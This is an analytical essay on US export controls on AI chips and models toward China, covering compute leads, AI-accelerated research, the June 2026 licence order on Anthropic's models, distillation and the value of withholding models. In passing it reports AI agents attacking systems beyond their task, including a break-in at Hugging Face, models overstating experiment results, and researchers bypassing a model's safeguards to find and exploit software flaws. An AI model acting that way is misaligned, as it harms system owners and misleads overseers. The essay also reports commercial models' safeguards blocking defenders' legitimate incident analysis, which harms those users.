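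Whether a lead grows depends on how much AI speeds up research in each country. Suppose a Chinese laboratory is six months behind an American one, and AI doubles the pace of research once a laboratory has good enough models. The American laboratory works at twice the old speed for six months before the Chinese laboratory doubles its own pace. The Chinese laboratory is then twice as far behind in capability, but it still reaches each new level six months after the American one. The lag in time grows only if the Chinese laboratory gets a smaller boost, for example because it has fewer chips for its automated researchers. If its pace rises by only half, it reaches the level that the American laboratory attained a year after speeding up ten months later than the American laboratory did.

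A compute advantage alone might not produce a lead at the longer end of Anthropic's range. The company cites an estimate that stricter controls would give the United States about 11 times China's compute. At the illustrative growth rates used earlier, which imply that effective compute grows 12-fold each year, China would lag by just under a year, and a two-year lag would require a 144-fold gap. If effective compute only quadrupled each year, an 11-fold gap would mean a lag of about 21 months, but the short-window argument assumes fast progress.

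Anthropic's evidence that controls already work includes an Epoch AI analysis, which found that since late 2021 American laboratories had increased their training compute about fivefold a year and Chinese ones only threefold. However, Chinese growth slowed almost a year before the first AI chip controls in October 2022, so the controls didn't start the slowdown, though they may have prolonged it.

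Even Anthropic expected the change to take time, writing in 2025 that American society could harness the major benefits of powerful AI in the five to ten years after it arrived. If that period begins in 2027, a chip shortage that lasts until 2034 would cover all of a five-year period and 70 percent of a ten-year one. If Chinese substitutes end the shortage in 2030, the shares fall to 60 and 30 percent.

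### Slowing China so that America can slow down

By the autumn of 2026, Anthropic's chief executive was making another case for the controls. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed that a swarm of AI agents had attacked computers unrelated to their task. He thought an extra year or two before models became critically capable could greatly reduce the danger. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that the essay also called on Washington to keep powerful chips and chipmaking machines from China.

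The two requests are connected because, as Rhodium Group explains the reasoning, the United States can risk slowing down only if something also slows China. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days during which a company could not use a significantly better model to improve its next ones. Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) reports that Amodei thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China. Amodei backs the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security export-control bills.

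The United States could probably accept the waiting period under the present controls without losing its lead. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five. Most estimates put the best Chinese models three to ten months behind. Amodei's extra year or two would exceed that lead, but it roughly matches the lead that Anthropic hopes stricter controls would create.

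But if American laboratories use a year of their lead to make their models safe, China gets a year closer, so the same controls can't give the United States both time for safety work and the full strategic advantage. Lifland, who works at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks making AI safe would take many years of slowdown, far more than any lead the United States has. He would pause first and negotiate with China, and try to slow China down only if the talks failed.

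Anthropic has a lot of money at stake. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the company was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public on the promise of a $30 trillion market. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, quoted by Stan, notes that it competes with Chinese open-source models. Chip controls would hold those competitors back, and a universal slowdown could protect whoever was ahead. Anthropic has also turned away customers because of its views. Chhabra (2025), who works on its national security policy, told a Senate committee that it refuses to serve majority-Chinese-owned companies anywhere. Neither its financial interests nor its willingness to lose customers shows whether its forecast is right.

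### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The best evidence that AI is already speeding up AI progress comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, infer that AI was speeding up progress about 1.7 times. All of them now expect an automated researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather do without human researchers than without the AI, even if it could hire the best in the world. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent.

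Their forecasts have changed a lot in a short time. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had reported almost no change. Earlier that year, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the pace predicted in the group's best-known scenario, a figure they later raised to 75 percent. It is sensible to change a forecast when new evidence arrives, but much of this change rests on one METR estimate with a wide range. At the bottom of that range, similar arithmetic gives an AI-driven speed-up of only about 1.2 times.

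In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye 2026), Epoch AI tested whether models could do the harder task of inventing a new method without help. Human researchers had recently published a technique that lets a model teach itself from its own mistakes. Models with no exposure to the paper had to find an innovation that improved performance as much, and they could run experiments costing thousands of dollars in computing time. The better of two models achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and the other 2 percent, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they had already been exposed to the technique. Because the test covers a single invention, it is weak evidence of how often AI might find others.

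The two findings are compatible. If AI could instantly do half of a team's work, such as writing code and running experiments, the team would work twice as fast even if people still had to think of every new method. For a tenfold speed-up, AI would have to do nine tenths of the work instantly, probably including much of what Epoch's models did badly.

Other tests also give mixed evidence. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present METR's latest results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The results show fast gains in the skills that matter for AI research, but those skills are also getting harder to measure. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong tested six models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's capability index, on real tasks from Epoch's office. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. AI is therefore probably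 speeding up research already, but full automation could still be one year or several years away.

### Turning a lead of months into power

The main objection to the short-window argument is that China could match an American model long before the American armed forces learn to use it well. If the United States builds a model that China cannot match for nine months, but the armed forces need five years to make good use of it, China will have an equivalent for more than four of those years. The history of radio and computers supports this objection.

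Anthropic answers that a government could field new AI capabilities "in weeks, not years", and its examples are autonomous targeting, finding software flaws and coordinating drone swarms. These differ a good deal in how much else a government would have to change to field them.

Of the ways AI could bring decisive gains, finding software flaws depends least on new factories or a new doctrine. Anthropic gave selected partners a model called Mythos Preview in April 2026, and the makers of the Firefox browser then fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. A small team at an intelligence agency could use an exclusive model to search Chinese systems in the same way. The value of the flaws it found is less certain. About an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Russian hackers disabled thousands of satellite modems there. Ukrainian forces found other ways to communicate,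 and Russia failed to take Kyiv. Hackers can steal secrets and cause confusion at a critical moment, but an army usually has to be ready to exploit the confusion.

A military headquarters can adopt an upgrade to its AI targeting software much faster than it adopted its first system. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps spent years reorganising around its Maven software, but it shouldn't need to repeat all of that to install a better model. An armed force that adopted mediocre AI early may therefore get much more from a nine-month lead than one that waited for the best.

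The Pentagon has struggled to field drones in the large numbers that swarms need. The same problem applies to missiles, submarines and satellites. AI might design a better interceptor in a week, but engineers would still have to test it, factories would have to build it and crews would have to learn when to fire it. China is strong in manufacturing and builds about half of the world's merchant ships. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks why people who call a lead in AI models decisive give so little weight to manufacturing, energy and logistics.

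China also has hundreds of nuclear warheads. For an American advantage to be decisive in a war, the United States would have to find and destroy nearly all the launchers and submarines that carry them, or shoot down the missiles fired by those it missed. Better models could help analysts search satellite images for mobile launchers, but the satellites, undersea sensors and interceptors would take years to build.

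AI research hardly depends on outside adoption, because laboratories can use their own models to do it. This supports the claim that a lead could grow, but the resulting models would still have to affect the world through hacking, weapons or the economy. Anthropic expects them to speed up research in chips, biotechnology and materials. If they could also design and run factories with little human help, past adoption lags would be a poor guide to how fast AI would spread. There is little sign of that so far, and people would still have to build the first such factories at the usual speed.

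Anthropic's position has become more cautious. In 2025 it wrote of a decisive advantage for whoever came first. A year later it warned that the word "race" can suggest a finish line that doesn't exist, and conceded that China could make up for weaker models by adopting AI faster. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, in Jeffrey Ding's ChinAI newsletter, accuses the company of holding unquestioned beliefs and ignoring contrary evidence. That seems too harsh, given the concession about adoption. But Anthropic does give little attention to how much of their home market Chinese chipmakers have already won.

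Bauschard also sees a contradiction in Amodei's argument. If AI becomes so powerful that factories and armies hardly matter, it isn't clear that the United States would still control it. Amodei takes that danger seriously, which is why he wants to slow down. In the fastest scenarios, then, a lead over China is worth having only if the leader can also keep its own AI under control.

### Would controls come too late?

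If powerful AI arrives in 2027, China will develop its version largely with chips it already has. Far more restricted chips are thought to have reached the country than were used to train GPT-4, and a new ban on sales would take at least a year to affect a rival's models.

Existing stocks of chips do lose value as newer chips improve. Anthropic cites a forecast that by 2027, training on older chips that comply with the export rules could cost ten times as much as training on current ones. Some controls also work quickly, since a data centre can cut off a Chinese customer without anyone retrieving a chip. The November 2026 rule may force some operators to cut off such customers. If decisive gains are close, limits on rented compute therefore deserve the most attention, and new controls on chipmaking equipment will probably come too late. If AI spreads slowly, these priorities are nearly reversed.

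Even if controls create a shortage of chips, they could fail to lengthen the American lead if copying American models stays easy. In July 2026, Anthropic said that Chinese companies were rapidly closing the gap by training on American models' answers without permission (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). Anthropic argues that copying also takes compute, so fewer chips would hinder it too.

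A laboratory could also keep its best model private and use it only to build the next one. Competitors would then have none of its answers to copy, so recursive self-improvement might lengthen the imitation lag, provided nobody stole the weights. But while the model stayed private, American companies and most of the armed forces would get nothing from it either.

### Taiwan and a less careful race

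A government that expects to fall permanently behind within two years has a reason to act before then. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that states would sabotage a rival's AI projects rather than let it gain complete dominance. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most American AI chips, would be an obvious target.

This danger is greater if the Chinese government expects AI to advance quickly, since if it expected slow gains it could wait for its own chips. But an invasion takes long preparation, and American data centres would keep running the chips they had, so destroying TSMC's factories in 2027 would do little to stop a model that was nearly finished. Hacking a laboratory or damaging a data centre would be a faster and less dangerous way to delay it. China would also have reason to fear a large American lead even without controls. The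 controls add to the danger mainly by widening that lead and by convincing Beijing that Washington intends to hold China back.

Chip controls could make AI development safer or more dangerous. Anthropic argues that a close race pushes companies to release models before testing them properly and makes governments reluctant to regulate. It reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In an American government test, one DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. These figures are good evidence that Chinese safeguards were weaker, but not that denying China chips would improve them. A wider lead over China also would not stop American companies from racing one another.

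Controls can also make an agreement harder to reach. China's commerce ministry called Amodei's September essay proof that the United States wants "technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator quoted by Stan, complained that Amodei wants China's cooperation while trying to hold it back. Yet that same month, with chip controls in force, Washington and Beijing took steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Limited cooperation therefore seems possible, although a hotline requires much less of China than a joint slowdown would.

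### Is China racing for superintelligence?

China's aims are one of the three uncertainties behind Sullivan and Feldman's eight worlds, and the evidence on them is mixed because companies and the state seem to want different things. DeepSeek's founder has long said that his goal is AI that matches people at most mental work. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that the company was aiming for superintelligence. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who expects AI to match his specialist work within a year. Liu writes that he has "no choice but to join the cruel arms race", since other companies would build the models anyway, and that he especially doesn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. His post suggests that talk of permanent American leadership motivates some of the people trying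 to catch up, though one employee's views don't show what the state's policy is.

The Chinese government's plans focus mostly on using AI. Its AI Plus targets concern adoption, and in April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, that AI development should be strongly oriented towards applications. Beijing's refusal to let in most of the H200s also suggests this focus. Anthropic sees the tens of billions of dollars that Beijing has put into AI and semiconductors as a sign that it wants to lead, but much of that money pays for chip self-reliance, which will take many years and better suits a long contest. Anthropic also says that Chinese laboratories have begun to keep their best models to themselves. They might be doing so to hide what the models can do, or because they need paying customers.

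On balance, the Chinese state appears to be prioritizing the use of AI, while the country's leading companies try to build the most advanced models their chips allow. That weakens the case for treating every month as critical and gives Washington some reason not to persuade Beijing that it is in a race. But Beijing could change course faster than it could build a chip industry. If Chinese leaders decided in 2027 that self-improving AI would be decisive, they could let in all the H200s waiting in Hong Kong and assign several companies' chips to a single laboratory. That laboratory's progress would depend heavily on how many advanced chips China had by then, so limits on China's supply have some value as insurance even if it is not racing now.

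## Do the same arguments apply to controls on AI models?

The same arguments apply only in part to controls on AI models. A chip control can keep a rival short of compute for years, but withholding a model delays a rival only until it gets an equivalent one, which in recent cases has taken months. A few months can help defenders repair software before attackers have the same tools, but make little difference to how a country's factories or armed forces use AI over several decades.

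### Why models are harder to hold back than chips

A single leak can defeat a control on a model's weights, because a thief can make as many copies as he likes at almost no cost, and nobody can recall them. Publishing the weights has the same effect. Smuggled chips can't be copied this way, so a buyer in China who wants more of them needs another shipment.

Most customers use a model by sending requests over the internet to the developer's servers, without holding its weights. The developer can watch for misuse and cut off a customer within minutes, but only if it knows who the customer is. Customers can also save the model's answers and use them to train another model.

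A rival that copies a model still needs chips to run it. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot published in July 2026, is so large that Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 linked AI chips. Chip controls can therefore limit how much use a rival gets from a model it has copied.

### The 2025 licence for weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) was the first American attempt to control model weights. It required a licence to export the weights of any closed model trained on more than 10²⁶ computational operations. Officials would normally refuse licences for exports to places outside the United States and 18 close allies. The rule also covered models that foreign companies trained on chips made with American technology.

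BIS used training compute as a rough measure of a model's ability. It set the threshold for controls at 10²⁶ operations because weights of models below that level were already stored around the world, and it knew of no open-weight model above the threshold.

The exemptions were broad. Companies based in the allied countries could keep controlled weights in most other countries if they met security conditions. Open-weight models needed no licence at all, because BIS judged that their benefits to small companies and safety researchers outweighed the risks. A closed model was also exempt if it was weaker than the best open-weight model, since nobody would have a reason to steal it. The rule put no new limits on selling access to models over the internet.

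The framework exempted closed models weaker than the best open-weight model, so each control would last only until competitors released a stronger open-weight model. If the best open-weight model trails the best closed one by three to ten months, the closed model would need a licence for roughly that long after its release. The Trump administration abandoned the framework before companies had to comply, so nobody found out how well it would have worked.

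### The order of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It gave selected organisations Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for defending computer systems. Three days later Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, ordered the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The order applied to foreigners living in the United States and to Anthropic's foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

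Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal grounds in Lutnick's letter. The Export Control Reform Act lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets BIS require a licence when goods might reach military intelligence services in certain countries. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Lutnick gave this risk as his reason and that the countries included China and Russia.

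The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used it to identify several software flaws. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that many weaker models, including Moonshot's older Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. If so, Chinese intelligence officers could already get this particular help from a Chinese model. However, Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the finding. It also describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled people, so the government had reason to worry about the model even if the Amazon finding was minor.

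On 26 June the government let a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. It withdrew the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. Access to both models returned on 1 July. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order beforehand and that the law did not require them to.

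Mayer Brown considers the order legally new because it seems to treat a model itself as controlled technology, and it treats remote access to a model as an export. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had told companies that remote use of software was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests some lawmakers thought BIS lacked it. An American customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

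The order was meant to keep adversaries from harming the United States, but most of the harm fell on foreign users, who lost a tool that some of them used for security. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) note in *Sovereign by necessity?* that businesses and governments in allied countries had no warning and no contractual remedy. Chinese-owned companies lost much less, at least officially, because Anthropic already refused to serve them. Woodward and Rogoyski advise smaller countries to negotiate guarantees of access, run models on their own computers, and keep open-weight models as a fallback. Many of the best fallbacks are Chinese, so cutting off allies could send customers to China, which the order was meant to hold back.

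### How long could a control on one capability last?

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why a control on any single capability eventually stops working. Each year a dollar buys more computation, and better methods need less computation for the same result. This produces what they call an access effect, where more organisations can afford to train a model to a given standard, and a performance effect, where the same budget buys a better model.

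A company with a huge budget reaches a new capability first. A smaller company reaches it later and a hobbyist later still, but by then the first company has developed more advanced capabilities. Its lead can grow, because the largest developers have increased their spending faster than others and keep many of their best methods secret.

Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that the computation a dollar buys doubled about every two years, while better image-recognition methods halved the computation needed for a given result about every nine months. Together, these trends cut the cost of that result by a factor of about 3.6 a year. The cost of training one kind of image classifier fell at a similar rate, from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

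Suppose a model with a dangerous hacking ability costs $100 million to train today. Someone with a smaller, fixed budget can afford to train an equivalent after this delay:

delay in years = log(cost today ÷ budget) ÷ log(3.6)

If a developer spends $100 million training a model, a company with $10 million can afford to train an equivalent one after about 1.8 years, a company with $1 million after about 3.6 years, and a hobbyist with $10,000 after about 7.2 years. After 1.8 years, the original developer can also get ten times as much effective compute for its $100 million. These delays are only rough, because the rates of improvement used to calculate them come from image recognition and older chips.

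The calculation also assumes that everyone must train their own model. If a Chinese company publishes the weights of an equivalent model after five months, the hobbyist waits five months instead of seven years. A control delays access to a capability only until the quickest route succeeds, whether that is training a model, stealing one, copying another model's answers or downloading published weights.

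The value of the leader's remaining advantage depends on the task. Computers have read handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better model adds almost nothing and followers catch up. In direct contests, such as financial trading, a slightly better model can win most of the rewards. Hacking is closer to trading, because attackers and defenders race to find the same flaws.

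### Chinese models in American companies

In November, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and Select Committee on China (2026) published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. It describes how quickly such models can catch up in hacking. In September, an American developer reported that the newest model from China's Zhipu could build complete software attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release only five months earlier. Anyone can remove the safeguards from Zhipu's model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

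The gap had looked wider in July. In a test by the British and American governments, described by Woodward and Rogoyski, Kimi K3 failed to exploit any of 41 recent browser-engine flaws to run its own code, while the best closed models succeeded with about 20. The September claim came from a competitor of Zhipu and may rest on different tests, but one release could plausibly have closed much of the gap.

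American companies have taken up Chinese models because they are cheap, capable and easy to modify. The House report examined Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), which describes parts of the report, Airbnb runs modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One assistant built this way handles roughly 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer. Officials have little to inspect or license when there is no shipment, payment or contract.

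AI models still cross borders much faster than organisations change. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the three companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. These uses are helpful, but they fall far short of rebuilding a business around AI, and all three companies already depended on software.

In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) found that American developers adopted Chinese models at about the same rate as Chinese developers just after a release. Researchers at American companies also mentioned the models in their papers, but American patents hardly ever did. This may mean that formal commercial use lags. However, Jin and colleagues suspect that companies avoid naming Chinese models for legal and political reasons, so patents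 probably understate how much the models are used.

The House chairmen compare Chinese models to Huawei equipment, which Congress set up a $5 billion programme to remove from American networks. Yet they write that replacing a model can take months of work, which is modest by comparison. Their warning would be stronger if companies had rebuilt many processes around one model. Slow adoption therefore gives Washington time to encourage American alternatives before switching becomes expensive.

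Chip controls may have encouraged China's open models, and so made it harder to restrict models. Jin and colleagues measured how often developers made their own copies of software projects related to language models. Around major American policy announcements, weekly copying rose by 0.143 copies per project among Chinese developers and by 0.012 among American ones. The timing suggests that Chinese developers wanted technology that Washington couldn't take away, but it doesn't prove that the controls caused the change, and Beijing had promoted open collaboration since at least 2015.

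### Limits on distillation

To distil a stronger model, a developer asks it many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. The House report says federal investigations found major Chinese developers using fake accounts and networks of intermediaries to collect answers from American models. Such accounts let them get around bans on Chinese customers. In April 2026 the White House accused China of doing this on an industrial scale, according to MeriTalk's *Congress opens inquiry into Chinese AI and data security concerns*.

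Distillation strengthens what Pilz and colleagues call the access effect for the follower, without improving the leader's models. It narrows the gap but is a poor way for the follower to get ahead, because the follower's model mostly learns what another model can already do.

To limit distillation, an American company can check customers' identities, cap their usage, and look for suspicious patterns. These measures burden honest customers, and volume alone is a poor warning sign. Distillation involves tens of thousands of queries, according to MeriTalk, but an ordinary customer-service assistant such as Airbnb's also handles tens of thousands of exchanges a day. Banning all foreign access, as the June order did, would stop more distillation but would also give up most of the world market.

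It is unclear how much such limits would lengthen China's imitation lag. The House chairmen think much of China's apparent progress depends on American models' answers. If they are right, effective limits could add months to the lag. If Chinese laboratories rely mainly on their own methods, the limits would add very little. No public estimate shows how much of the progress comes from each source.

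### Who does withholding a model delay?

Withholding a model can also hinder defenders. In July 2026, an AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Its security team first tried to analyse more than 17,000 of the agent's recorded actions with leading commercial models hosted by other companies, but the models' safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack code. The team completed the analysis with GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines. OpenAI later traced the break-in mainly to one of its own research models, which it had been testing with reduced safeguards.

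Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, uses this incident to illustrate a mathematical model of the problem. The mathematical model has three groups: sophisticated adversaries, such as state hackers; opportunists, who attack only when it is easy; and defenders spread across many organisations. When a laboratory withholds an AI model, sophisticated adversaries and defenders each find a substitute after a random delay.

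In Commey's main example, sophisticated adversaries wait an average of 1.05 years for a substitute and defenders wait 1.43 years. After one year, 61 percent of adversaries have a substitute but only 50 percent of defenders do. By that point, publishing the model at the start would have helped a larger share of defenders than of adversaries. If defenders found substitutes sooner than adversaries, publishing would have helped a larger share of adversaries.

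That comparison doesn't settle whether to publish, because publication also helps opportunists and nobody can reverse it. Commey compared four policies: keeping control of access, giving selected defenders a head start before publication, publishing with safeguards, and publishing with almost none. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, keeping control was best in 25 percent of cases when adversaries were slowest to find substitutes and in 13 percent when they were fastest. Misuse by opportunists mattered more, as keeping control was best in 2.5 percent of cases when it was low and in 38 percent when it was high.

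These percentages are shares of combinations of assumptions, and they change a good deal when the ranges of those assumptions change. They support the modest conclusion that a short imitation lag weakens the case for withholding a model but doesn't make publication safe.

### What a few months are worth

A head start helps only if defenders finish their work before the rival gets an equivalent model and before the developer publishes its own. Commey gives the chance of this as

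chance = μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where μ is 1 divided by the average time defenders need, λ is 1 divided by the rival's average imitation lag, and τ is the length of the head start, all in years. In Commey's example defenders need 0.4 years, or about five months. The table uses a one-year head start and adds an illustrative second case, an organisation that needs ten years on average to rebuild its work around AI.

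| Rival's average imitation lag | Chance of finishing first: five-month software repair | Chance of finishing first: ten-year reorganisation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 38% | 2% |
| 6 months | 55% | 4% |
| 1 year | 69% | 6% |
| 2 years | 79% | 8% |

The rival's lag greatly affects whether the software repair finishes first, but hardly affects whether the reorganisation does. Even if the developer never published the model and the rival took two years to imitate it, the reorganisation would have only a 17 percent chance of finishing first.

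A government could withhold each new model, but the delays would not accumulate. If a rival needs five months to copy each model, it stays five months behind. That lag matters far more if AI takes three years to bring decisive gains than if it takes forty.

If AI brings decisive gains quickly, a five-month lead could therefore be worth protecting, especially if a laboratory uses the time to speed up its own research. Guarding weights against theft would then matter more than licensing their export, because licensing doesn't stop theft and one stolen copy removes the whole lead. If AI spreads slowly, the harm from a broad control is harder to justify, because a foreign tax office that loses its model overnight has good reason to build its next system on one that the US government can't switch off.

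A delay also helps less when defenders have nothing to repair. Pilz and colleagues note that even a very capable model might not find a cure for a toxic agent that a weaker model helped to design. Against that kind of danger, a few months' warning could help a government restrict dangerous materials or stockpile protective equipment, but it wouldn't remove the weakness as a software patch does.

Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that the immediate problem may be that AI finds software flaws faster than organisations can fix them. A software company might write a patch in a day, but a hospital might wait months to install it because it can't risk interrupting the machines that depend on the old version.
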